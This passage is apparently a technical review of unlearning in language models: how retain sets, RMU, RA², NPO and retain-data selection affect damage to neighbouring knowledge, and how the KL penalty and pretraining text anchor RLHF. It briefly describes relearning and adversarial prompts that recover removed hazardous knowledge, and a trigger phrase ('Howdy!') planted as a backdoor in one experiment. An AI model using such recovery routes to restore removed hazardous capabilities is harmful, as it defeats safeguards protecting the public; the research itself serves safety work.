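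CUT reduced the computer security score more in Yi-34B, from 84.0% to 46.0%, while the model's overall MMLU score fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues accept that CUT cannot determine from WikiText exactly which knowledge to keep, and they released their unused retain sets in the hope that later methods would make better use of them.

They also ran CUT on school and university subjects, using textbooks as forget sets. Removing international and professional law from Zephyr lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics left mathematics almost unchanged, at 33.5% against 34.6%, but a score that close to guessing had little room to fall. Dang and colleagues removed the same three areas using Adaptive RMU, with WikiText as the retain set. When they applied it at layer 7, accuracy on the removed subjects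 fell to between 23.8% and 27.0%, and accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. In that case general text did not protect even general knowledge, perhaps because law and economics textbooks resemble encyclopaedia articles more than virology papers do.

WikiText is still a common choice. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) uses it for WMDP because its content is "presumed unrelated to the forget set". *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) also pairs it with WMDP and measures retention by accuracy on MMLU, which a loss like the one in virology would barely change. For a second benchmark, which tests the removal of knowledge about famous people, the same paper builds a retain set closer to the forget set, using Wikipedia passages about 50 other famous people.

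Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since attackers and defenders use much of the same cybersecurity knowledge. Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the original. This spares approved users the side effects but does not help a student with a question about introductory virology.

### A later test of the close retain sets

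Dang and colleagues ran Adaptive RMU on Zephyr with the unused biology and cybersecurity retain sets in place of WikiText. They tried redirecting activations at each layer from 3 to 31 in turn. Before unlearning, the model scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio, 43.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 58.1% on MMLU.

Unlearning at 25 of the 29 layers caused almost no forgetting, as expected from the relearning argument. At layers 6 and 10, WMDP-Bio fell to 28.1% and 29.6%, but MMLU collapsed to 30.1% and 29.3%. Layer 8 gave partial forgetting and an MMLU score of 38.3%. The best compromise was at layer 7, where WMDP-Cyber fell to 33.3% and MMLU only to 57.6%, but WMDP-Bio stayed at 62.6%. Dang and colleagues got far better results with WikiText on Mistral-7B. At layer 6, WMDP-Bio fell from 67.3% to 27.5% and WMDP-Cyber from 44.1% to 26.8%, while MMLU fell only from 58.7% to 55.8%.

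Dang and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap between the two kinds of text. On average, 20.8% of the single words in a biology retain document also appeared in a given forget document, as did 5.5% of its two-word sequences. For cybersecurity, the figures were 27.5% and 12.3%. The two-word figures are more informative, because any two English texts share words such as "the" and "of". But shared wording cannot be the whole explanation, because cybersecurity had the higher two-word overlap and was still the subject that the model partly forgot at layer 7.

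The collapse in MMLU scores needs a different explanation. A retain set of biology papers and computer code contains little of the history, law or everyday prose that WikiText had covered, so the retain loss may not have protected performance on most of MMLU. If so, a mixture of close and general text, like the retain set in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, might do better than either alone.

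This experiment is evidence against swapping in the close sets without other changes. Dang and colleagues kept the settings they had used with WikiText, so close retain text may still be useful with other settings. A fair comparison would require tuning α and the forgetting strength separately for each retain set.

### Harmless questions in hazardous-looking contexts

Subject scores can still miss damage that appears only when a prompt mentions the removed material. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks by Thaker and colleagues, showed this by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget set. Accuracy should not fall, because the right answer remains and the new option is usually absurd, but the accuracy of RMU models fell nearly to the level of guessing.

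*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to answer such questions forget-adjacent utility and measures it with three tests. MMLU Perturbed again replaces one wrong answer. WMDP→MMLU puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an ordinary MMLU question and scores only the MMLU question. Bio-MNCP adds a short label to the question. An accounting question, for example, might begin with "Context label: biosecurity risk" in one version and "Context label: general biology" in the other. The reported accuracy is for the version with the biosecurity label.

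In the paper's opening comparison, RMU scores 56.4% on plain MMLU questions and 29.4% when a WMDP question comes first. The paper's own method, RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction), scores 56.6% and 43.0%. All the unlearned models in this comparison used WikiText as the retain set. The table gives average percentages over ten training runs on Zephyr. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training on the activations, added to make removed behaviour harder to recover.

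| Test | Initial model | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 29.8 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| MMLU Perturbed | 61.1 | 52.6 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| WMDP→MMLU | 55.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 42.2 |
| Bio-MNCP | 53.1 | 50.2 | 42.3 | 56.7 |

The initial model is the right comparison in each row, because the altered prompts also change how hard the questions are. It scores higher on MMLU Perturbed than on MMLU, presumably because an absurd option is easy to rule out. Putting a WMDP question first lowers its score by about two points, but lowers RMU's by 27. RMU-LAT has the highest MMLU score of the three unlearned models but the lowest score on every forget-adjacent test, so a developer who chose among them by MMLU would pick the one that does worst near the removed subject.

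A few words in a harmless prompt can make the RMU model's output incoherent. The model answered chlorophyll when asked what pigment makes plants green, but it produced "This is a saaaa" when the prompt first said that the question appeared in a biosecurity review and needed no operational details. The analysis by Dang and colleagues predicts this behaviour for hazardous text.

Of the three tests, WMDP→MMLU gives the clearest result. RMU and RA² differ by nearly 13 points, and the standard deviation across runs is two points for RMU and less than one for RA². Bio-MNCP is much weaker evidence. Its scores come from a single run and are almost exact multiples of 1/64, which suggests that it has only 64 questions, so RMU's loss of 2.9 points would be about two questions. On MMLU Perturbed, RMU's 52.6% conflicts with the near-guessing score in *Position*, although the substitution appears to be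 the same. Differences in how the two groups trained their RMU models may explain this, in which case the size of the effect depends heavily on training settings.

### Retain activations as destinations

RMU uses the retain set only to keep activations on harmless text from changing. Ling and colleagues also use it to supply targets for the activations on hazardous text. They reason that RMU's random target is unlike anything the later layers normally process. When a harmless prompt contains a hazardous term, some of its activations move towards that target, and the later layers can no longer use them. If hazardous text instead produced activations typical of ordinary text, the model might still be able to answer a harmless question that appears alongside it.

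In Zephyr, the method first runs WikiText through the model and stores 5,000 activations from layer 7, chosen to be as far apart as possible. These serve as landmarks. For each token of hazardous text, it finds the three landmarks closest in direction and gives them weights that add up to 1, with more weight for closer ones:

weight of landmark j = exp(−dⱼ/τ) / sum of exp(−d/τ) over the three

Here d is one minus the cosine of the angle between the token's activation and a landmark, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour closer landmarks. The forget loss is the weighted average of these distances, so training turns the activation towards those of nearby ordinary text. A retain loss like RMU's keeps WikiText activations in place one layer higher, at layer 8. The landmarks are updated from new WikiText batches as the model changes.

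Ling and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the forget loss, so that hazardous activations moved away from the landmarks. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio still fell to 29.5%, and MMLU accuracy was slightly higher, at 57.1%. But accuracy on WMDP→MMLU dropped from 43.0% to 24.0%, the level of guessing. Since the two versions differed only in direction and forgot about equally well, this is strong evidence that it matters where the activations are moved. Removing the retain loss altogether reduced MMLU accuracy to 26.8%, so moving activations toward good landmarks does not replace an ordinary anchor.

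A method that leaves hazardous text near ordinary text might only hide the knowledge. Ling and colleagues tested whether putting a harmless MMLU question in front of a WMDP question would bring it back. The model scored 29.6% on biology and 25.3% on cybersecurity, about the same as without the extra question. This check did not include further training, which would be a more demanding test of whether the knowledge is gone.

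RA²'s advantage over RMU also depends on how much the model forgets. With a forget weight of 0.0100, RA² averaged 30.6% on the two WMDP subjects and 44.6% on WMDP→MMLU. Raising the weight to 0.0133 reduced these to 28.1% and 32.6%. RMU averaged 27.6% and 29.5%, so most of the gap on WMDP→MMLU disappeared when the two methods forgot nearly equally. Other settings preserved more of that gap. With 2,000 landmarks and the usual weight, RA² averaged 28.6% on WMDP and 39.4% on WMDP→MMLU. A single score for each method is therefore of little use for comparing them unless they have forgotten equally.

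Negative preference optimization (NPO) also does better than RMU on these questions. It treats hazardous text as a rejected answer and makes smaller updates as that text becomes less probable. In a separate comparison by Ling and colleagues, NPO scored 29.9% on WMDP and 45.3% on WMDP→MMLU, slightly above RA² in the main table, though its MMLU score was lower, at 54.2%. NPO does not specify a destination for hazardous activations, so a poor destination is probably not the only cause of forget-adjacent damage. Combining NPO with RA² gave a better result, with 29.8% on WMDP, 49.1% on WMDP→MMLU and 57.3% on MMLU.

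None of this removes the side effect. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model that Ling and colleagues also tested, accuracy on WMDP→MMLU fell from 73.0% before unlearning to 44.5% after RMU and 50.6% after RA². RA² improved more on RMU for plain MMLU questions, where accuracy was 72.9% before unlearning, 57.3% after RMU and 66.6% after RA².

### How many retain texts are needed

If WikiText mainly serves as a sample of ordinary English, a small amount might be enough. Ling and colleagues trained RA² on Zephyr with 500 WikiText passages, then with smaller and smaller subsets. They kept the total number of passage presentations the same, so each passage appeared more often in the smaller subsets.

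| Retain passages | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 |

MMLU scores did not decline steadily, and with 25 passages the score was only half a point lower than with 500. This may be partly because the method seems to choose its first landmarks from only about 30 passages even in a normal run, so a set of 25 is a smaller change than it sounds.

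The rise in WMDP→MMLU could mean that smaller retain sets reduce damage to knowledge close to what is removed, or that the model forgot less. In the experiments on forgetting strength, a model that scored 53.9% on this test still averaged 49.7% on WMDP, so it had forgotten hardly anything. Ling and colleagues list no WMDP scores for the smaller retain sets, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

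The lowest MMLU score came with 250 passages rather than 25. The drop of 3.7 points is far larger than RA²'s standard deviation of 0.06 points across the ten runs in the main comparison. The choice of passages may therefore have mattered more than their number.

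## Which retained examples suffer, and how to choose them

A retain set helps most if it covers the knowledge that unlearning would otherwise damage. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove for two simple kinds of model that this knowledge lies close to the deleted data. They measure damage against a model retrained from scratch without the deleted examples, so they don't count losses that retraining would also cause.

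### Why the damage is local

Their first result concerns linear regression, where the model predicts a number from the dot product of its parameters θ and an example's features x. Gradient ascent unlearns one example, x_f, by raising its squared error. The gradient of that error is 2 × error × x_f, so each step of size η moves the parameters along x_f and multiplies the error by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². This changes the prediction for a retained example x_q only in proportion to its overlap with x_f, the dot product x_q · x_f. After T steps, the expected squared error on x_q exceeds the retrained model's by

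excess loss ≈ σ² × (x_q · x_f)² × c, where c = {[(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] / ‖x_f‖²}²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training data, and the omitted terms shrink as the number of training examples grows. The factor c is the same for every retained example, so only the overlap determines which ones suffer.

Suppose x_f is (1, 0), 2η is 0.1, σ² is 1 and training runs for ten steps. The error on x_f grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, so c is 1.59², or 2.54. The table gives the excess loss for four retained examples of length 1.

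| Retained example | Overlap with x_f | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.63 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 1.63 |

The last example suffers as much as the first, because on average a prediction becomes less accurate whichever way it moves.

The update doesn't change the prediction for (0, 1), so an anchor there would have no effect. An anchor on (0.8, 0.6) would resist the update, which is the argument for choosing retain data close to the forget set. But it can also move the damage elsewhere. In the earlier two-parameter example, if the prediction for (0.8, 0.6) must not change, the parameters can move only along (0.6, −0.8), and raising the error on x_f by the same amount increases the excess loss on (0, 1) from 0 to 4.5. The effect may be milder in a large model, which has many more directions to move in, but it is a reason not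 to anchor on near neighbours alone.

Dolgova and Stich's second setting is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. The dot product θ · x is now a logit, and the model has enough parameters to fit every example. Unlearning trains the forget set on random labels. If the model is not also fine-tuned on retained data, the change in a retained example's logit depends on how much of the example lies in the directions the forget set spans. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, also shrinks the logits in general. If training continues to convergence, every logit goes to zero and the model gives both labels a probability of 50%, which is not what retraining would produce.

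In the limit of very weak weight decay, adding the complete retain set restores agreement with the retrained model on every retained training example, so a test on the retain set would show no damage. Predictions on new examples can still suffer. Suppose x_f is the same as before and the only retained example is (0.6, 0.8), with a logit of 2. Retraining finds the smallest parameters that fit it, (1.2, 1.6). Unlearning has to keep that logit at 2 while bringing the logit of x_f to 0, which requires (0, 2.5). For a new example at (0.8, 0.6), the retrained model gives a probability of 87% and the unlearned model 82%. At (0.96, 0.28), which is closer to x_f, they give 83% and 67%.

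Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in an image classifier after deleting half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used influence unlearning, which estimates from the curvature of the loss how the parameters would differ without the deleted data. On the whole test set, it was nearly as accurate as retraining, at 71.5% against 72.1%. On couches, it scored 32.0%, while retraining scored 49.6%. The theorems assume fixed features, but a language model's features change as it trains, so the theorems can only suggest what to look for in language models.

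### Neighbours in topic and neighbours in form

In a language model, closeness could mean several things. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compares three of them in experiments that remove knowledge about named people. If the person is J. K. Rowling, domain neighbours are people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. Entity neighbours are people closely linked to her, such as Emma Watson, and their Wikipedia page and hers must link to each other. Syntactically similar neighbours are questions with the same form about someone unrelated. If the forget set asks when Rowling was born, one such neighbour is "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

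*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) calls the first two types indirect and direct neighbours. Its direct neighbours also include places and need only a one-way link. For example, facts about Florence count as direct neighbours of Benedetto Varchi, a historian born there, although Florence's page doesn't link back to his.

To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee mask the names in two questions and count the single-character edits that turn one into the other:

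similarity = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer question

"When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits in 17 characters, so their similarity is 0.88. The measure therefore reflects spelling more than grammar, and it gives a high similarity score to a question about a date and one about a place.

Chang and Lee removed ten prominent people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also removed some of the invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious biographies, from a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on it. For the real people, they kept only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. They used gradient ascent, NPO, training on "I don't know" answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer such an answer to the original one. They tuned every method to a forgetting score between 0.65 and 0.75, so differences in forgetting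 explain little of the result. They measured damage as the percentage fall in the average of four scores: word overlap, similarity of meaning, the probability of the correct answer, and factual agreement with it.

Questions syntactically similar to those in the forget set lost the most under all four methods, for both real and invented people. Domain and entity neighbours lost about the same amount. Questions that shared both form and topic with the forget set lost more than those that shared only one. Among questions of similar form, those about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters mostly lost more than those about people, even though the forget set was about people.

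It is less certain that syntax itself causes the damage. When Chang and Lee reworded each question in three ways, the syntactically similar group still lost more than the dissimilar one. If the model had only learned to avoid a sentence pattern, rewording should have removed much of the gap. Questions like "When was X born?" also ask for the same type of fact, and rewording doesn't change that. The damage may therefore spread to questions about the same type of fact as well as to those with similar wording.

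Chang and Lee then used each set in turn as the retain set and tested all three. With next-token loss, training on syntactically similar questions preserved that group better than training on either of the other sets, by 14.7 percentage points on average. With a KL penalty, the advantage was 7.35 points. The syntactically similar set also often matched or beat the domain and entity sets on their own questions, which made it the best single choice of the three for removing named people.

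The same kind of data can also bring the forgotten facts back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed ten TOFU authors from a model and then trained it further on one of two harmless sets. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model was meant to forget. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, while training on the second recovered names within a few updates.

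Yoon and colleagues took the second set from TOFU's own retain data, so it is close to what Chang and Lee recommend. Chang and Lee's result can still hold, because in their experiment the forget loss acts at the same time and opposes any recovery. The risk resembles the one that led Li and colleagues to avoid close retain text for hazardous biology. Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to reword the forget set's questions into varied forms before unlearning, rather than change the retain set. The rewording made relearning harder and reduced the loss of utility for a given amount of forgetting.

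### Predicting damage before training

If closeness determines damage, a developer could estimate the damage from the data alone. Su, Shah and Le tested this in *PreUnlearn* (2026) with WikiText passages grouped into ten topics. They built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each and ran three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss.

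The table shows how gradient ascent affected Llama. The perplexity figures are averages over all the forget sets, and the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions based on the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | −9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.80 | −3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.42 | −2.9 points |

Average damage decreased in this order in all six combinations of model and method, so it was local in the sense that Dolgova and Stich describe. But accuracy fell almost as much on other topics as on the same topic, so the damage extended well beyond neighbours.

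To compare runs that forget different amounts, Su and colleagues divide the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on an evaluation set by the logarithm of the ratio on the forget set. A value of 0 means no side effect, and 1 means perplexity rose by the same factor on both sets. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

They trained regression models to predict this value from 80 features, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). Computing these features requires neither gradients nor an unlearned model. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best regression explained 82% of the variance on topics left out of its training, and 71% on a further topic kept aside until the end. On Qwen, the regressions explained between 26% and 75% of the variance on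 that last topic, depending on their type, so a developer would need to know in advance which type to trust.

The strongest single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. For Llama, features based only on these averages had rank correlations with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.35 for NPO, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 for the full set of features. For UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the forgotten tokens, the correlations were 0.60 for the averages alone and 0.59 for the full set. Elsewhere, Su and colleagues report correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. Both sets of figures supposedly come from the same kind of test, so it is unclear how well the method ranks risks.

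Su and colleagues suggest adding retain data where the predicted damage is high, but they tested only the predictions, not whether a retain set chosen this way works better. Their regression also needs 90 completed unlearning runs with the same model and method before it can make predictions. It scores only existing evaluation sets, while a broad retain set can protect knowledge that nobody thought to list. A retain set limited to the highest predicted risks would also leave out other topics, where gradient ascent did about half as much damage as on the forget set. Prediction is therefore better suited to weighting the parts of a broad retain set than to replacing it.

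### Meaning, syntax or representation

Su and colleagues found that similarity of meaning was informative, while Chang and Lee found that form mattered more than topic. These results are compatible because Su and colleagues used encyclopaedia passages, which have no common question form and so could not show an effect like the one Chang and Lee found. With short questions, form varies a great deal and often determines the kind of answer.

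Similarity in the model's representations can explain both. Yoon and colleagues found that questions of the same form lay closer to the forgotten ones in the unlearned model's activations than questions about the same authors did, and that training on them moved the parameters in more similar directions. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the closer retained examples were to the forget set in a language model's representation space, the more word overlap they lost with the model's original answers. The theorem also concerns overlap between features, whatever makes them similar. Similarity in representation is therefore the best supported of the three predictors, but none of these experiments compares all three on the same retained examples.

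### Rules for choosing retain data

Bushipaka and colleagues studied how to pair retained examples with forgotten ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to forget 20 little-known people, using 98 questions to forget and 1,801 to retain. 1:1 sampling uses only as many retain questions in each pass through the data as there are forget questions. Cyclic sampling goes through all the retain questions and repeats the forget questions as needed, so it often pairs a person with an unrelated neighbour. Modular sampling pairs each person's questions only with that person's neighbours, and pairs general-knowledge questions at random.

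After four passes, 1:1 sampling had preserved utility but removed almost nothing, probably mainly because it had trained on too little data. Cyclic sampling uses about 18 times as many pairs per pass. When Bushipaka and colleagues extended 1:1 sampling to 100 passes with DPO, the forgetting score reached 0.79 and utility was 0.78, above its starting value of 0.73. Modular and cyclic sampling are easier to compare because they use similar amounts of data. With DPO, modular sampling raised the forgetting score by 12% over cyclic sampling with no loss of utility, but with NPO the gain was small.

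They also found that indirect neighbours preserved more utility than direct ones with all three unlearning methods, but the indirect retain set was more than twice as large. An equal mixture of the two types gave the highest utility with DPO and NPO, despite being smaller than the indirect set. But the mixture did not improve both forgetting and utility, so the recommendation to mix neighbour types has only partial support.

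Xu and colleagues keep the whole retain set but draw its closest members more often. They sort the retained examples by distance from the forget set in representation space, with rank 1 for the closest, and sample each in proportion to

weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank/m)

where m is the number of examples that receive extra weight. With 1,000 retained examples, an m of 200 and a β of 2, for instance, the closest example has a weight of almost 3 and the hundredth a weight of 2. The nearest fifth of the set then supplies a third of the draws instead of a fifth, so most of the anchor remains broad. The distances barely changed during training, so one calculation at the start is enough.

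Xu and colleagues tested this rule as the last addition to a reinforcement learning method for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about real people. They trained with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so they should be low for the facts the model is meant to forget and high for neighbouring ones.

| Score | PPO, uniform | PPO, weighted | GRPO, uniform | GRPO, weighted |
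|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | 61.6 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| Forgotten facts, all tests | 24.0 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts | 26.8 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |

The weighting recovered about six points on neighbouring facts and barely changed the overall forgetting score. The initial model had scored 87.6 on those facts, so most of the damage remained. Adversarial prompts, which try to draw out the forgotten facts, became more successful under both algorithms. Extra training on close neighbours may have made the removed knowledge easier to reach, as Yoon and colleagues' results would suggest.

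Retain data can also be chosen using gradients. *GRACE* (2026) selects it by gradient projection, and *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose both the forget set and the retain set. Its method, RASLIK, starts from a single unwanted output and searches the training data for examples that influence it. It puts examples in the forget set if their loss gradients point in nearly the same direction as the output's, and in the retain set if they point in nearly the opposite direction. Random projections compress the gradients to make the search practical.

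This retain set is very different from a set of neighbours at risk of damage. A small step that raises the loss on the unwanted output changes the loss on any other example in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients are opposed, the other example improves at first, and training on it pushes the model further from the unwanted output. The improvement may not last. In the linear-regression example, suppose the initial error is 1 on x_f and −1 on (0.8, 0.6), so the gradients are opposed. After ten steps of gradient ascent on x_f, the squared error on the retained example has fallen from 1 to 0.08, but after twenty it has risen to 12.8.

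Liu and colleagues tested RASLIK on OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, with two unlearning methods and two tasks. In one task, the model had learned to respond with science fiction to any instruction that began with "Howdy!". One comparison combined RASLIK's forget set with a random retain set, according to the results caption, although the main text describes the forget set as the random one. For OLMo with next-token loss on the retain set, choosing that set with RASLIK instead of at random raised the word-overlap score on ordinary prompts from 0.511 to 0.555 and lowered it on trigger prompts from 0.290 to 0.272. RASLIK's choice improved both retention and forgetting in four of the eight combinations of model, method and task, and improved one at the expense of the other in the remaining four.

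The differences in retention were all smaller than 0.05. Liu and colleagues report retention of both 0.207 and 0.147 for a baseline that is given the true target examples, apparently with the same settings on Pythia. Variation between runs could therefore explain much of the gain. The experiments also don't show whether opposed gradients are better than near neighbours, because the baselines that rank examples by embedding or shared keywords took their retain sets from the least similar examples.

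## The KL penalty and pretraining data in RLHF

Unlike a retain set, the KL penalty in RLHF applies to text that the policy writes during training. The behavior it protects therefore depends on the developer's prompts and on how the policy has learned to answer them.

### Where the KL penalty applies

Let π be the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

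average over x and y of { r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] }

The prompts come from a set the developer collected, and π generates the responses. The reverse KL divergence for each prompt is the average of the logarithm over those responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward at the end of the response.

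The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it gives little weight to continuations that the policy now rarely produces. Suppose the initial model began half of its replies with a direct answer and half with a list, and training has cut the share of direct answers to 1%. A change in how the model continues a direct answer then adds a fiftieth as much to the penalty as it would have at the start.

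The best policy for a given prompt has a known form, which Lin and colleagues give:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 148 when β is 0.02, but by only 1.05 when β is 2. The policy can therefore learn little from preferences when β is large. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so values of β from different papers are comparable only if the reward scales match.

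### Adding pretraining text

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this objective to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. They trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with PPO and found that several abilities had declined. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a second anchor:

PPO-ptx objective = RLHF objective + γ × average over pretraining passages of ln π(passage)

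The new term is next-token loss with its sign reversed. Its contexts are the beginnings of passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and its targets are the tokens that follow. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The two coefficients multiply different quantities, so the larger one does not necessarily mean a stronger anchor.

The two anchors cover very different text. The RL prompts were about 31,000 requests from OpenAI's customers. In a similar set, which Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model, 45.6% of requests asked the model to generate text, 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text, and 1.9% asked it to extract information. More than 96% of the data was in English. The KL penalty would therefore rarely have applied to reading comprehension or translation from French, two of the abilities that declined.

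### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues tested both remedies on the smallest model, using two reading comprehension tests. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and DROP has questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage. With γ at zero, they raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its default. They used the pretrained GPT model as the reference, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose scores they hoped to recover. The losses remained, and the reward fell sharply. Adding pretraining text with γ at 20 or more reversed the losses with a smaller drop in reward. A γ of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes, and human ratings of the responses hardly depended on its exact value.

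This result fits the argument that a penalty protects the model's behavior in the contexts where it applies. With β at 2, the best policy would behave almost exactly like pretrained GPT on customers' prompts, yet reading comprehension stayed below GPT's level. But PPO-ptx changed the loss as well as the contexts, and it added eight pretraining examples for every RL episode. Ouyang and colleagues don't report testing a KL penalty on pretraining text, which would have separated these factors. Shi and colleagues moved one penalty between sets of contexts, so their experiment is cleaner evidence about the effect of the contexts, although it involved no RLHF.

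The table gives scores for the largest models. SQuADv2 and DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and translation scores measure overlap with a human translation. Few-shot prompts, unlike zero-shot prompts, include worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
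| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Pretraining text recovered 78% of the zero-shot loss on SQuADv2 and 74% of the few-shot loss on DROP, but only 15% of the zero-shot loss on DROP. Most of the zero-shot loss on DROP probably came before reinforcement learning, since supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the score to 15.8. The supervised model in the table only approximates PPO's starting point, because it trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while the PPO models started from a version that trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

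The smaller models recovered only when the prompt included worked examples. At 1.3 billion parameters, PPO-ptx scored 58.3 on few-shot SQuADv2, compared with 48.1 for PPO and 58.9 for GPT. On the zero-shot version it scored 45.5, compared with 45.4 for PPO and 52.0 for GPT. The 6-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A prompt with several solved questions may look more like a web page, and so more like the anchor, than a single instruction does.

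### Pretrained behaviour returns on plain text

Two tests of bias provide further evidence of this dependence on context, although Ouyang and colleagues included them for another reason. Winogender compares sentences that differ in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic. CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's name. Ouyang and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choice between the two versions, which is 1 bit if the model has no preference and 0 if it is certain. They tested the sentences alone and after an instruction to complete them respectfully and without bias. These are the entropies for the largest models:

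| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, respectful instruction | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, respectful instruction | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

Without an instruction, the entropy of PPO-ptx was within 0.01 bits of GPT-3's on both tests at all three sizes. With the instruction, it was at least 0.1 bits lower in every case. Pretraining text contains many ordinary sentences and few requests to be respectful, so the anchor seems to have restored GPT-3's behaviour mainly where the prompt looked like ordinary text. Models with equal entropies can still prefer different sentences, but the match across six comparisons is unlikely to be chance.

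### What the pretraining anchor costs

Bringing back pretrained behaviour can also bring back faults that RLHF had reduced. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With this prompt, GPT-3's answers were true 43.8% of the time, PPO's 94.4% and PPO-ptx's 61.0%. Evasive replies count as true, but a gap remains when answers must be both true and informative: GPT-3 scored 24.2%, PPO 58.8% and PPO-ptx 31.5%.

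The anchor reduced truthfulness much less with a plain question-and-answer prompt, where 75.5% of PPO's answers and 71.2% of PPO-ptx's were true. In the smallest model, however, it removed PPO's whole gain over GPT even with the plain prompt. PPO scored 54.6%, PPO-ptx 29.7% and GPT 31.2%. The anchor probably lowers truthfulness because web text repeats many of the misconceptions in the test. Ouyang and colleagues did not check this, for example by filtering the pretraining passages, though they suggest filtering to reduce harmful output.

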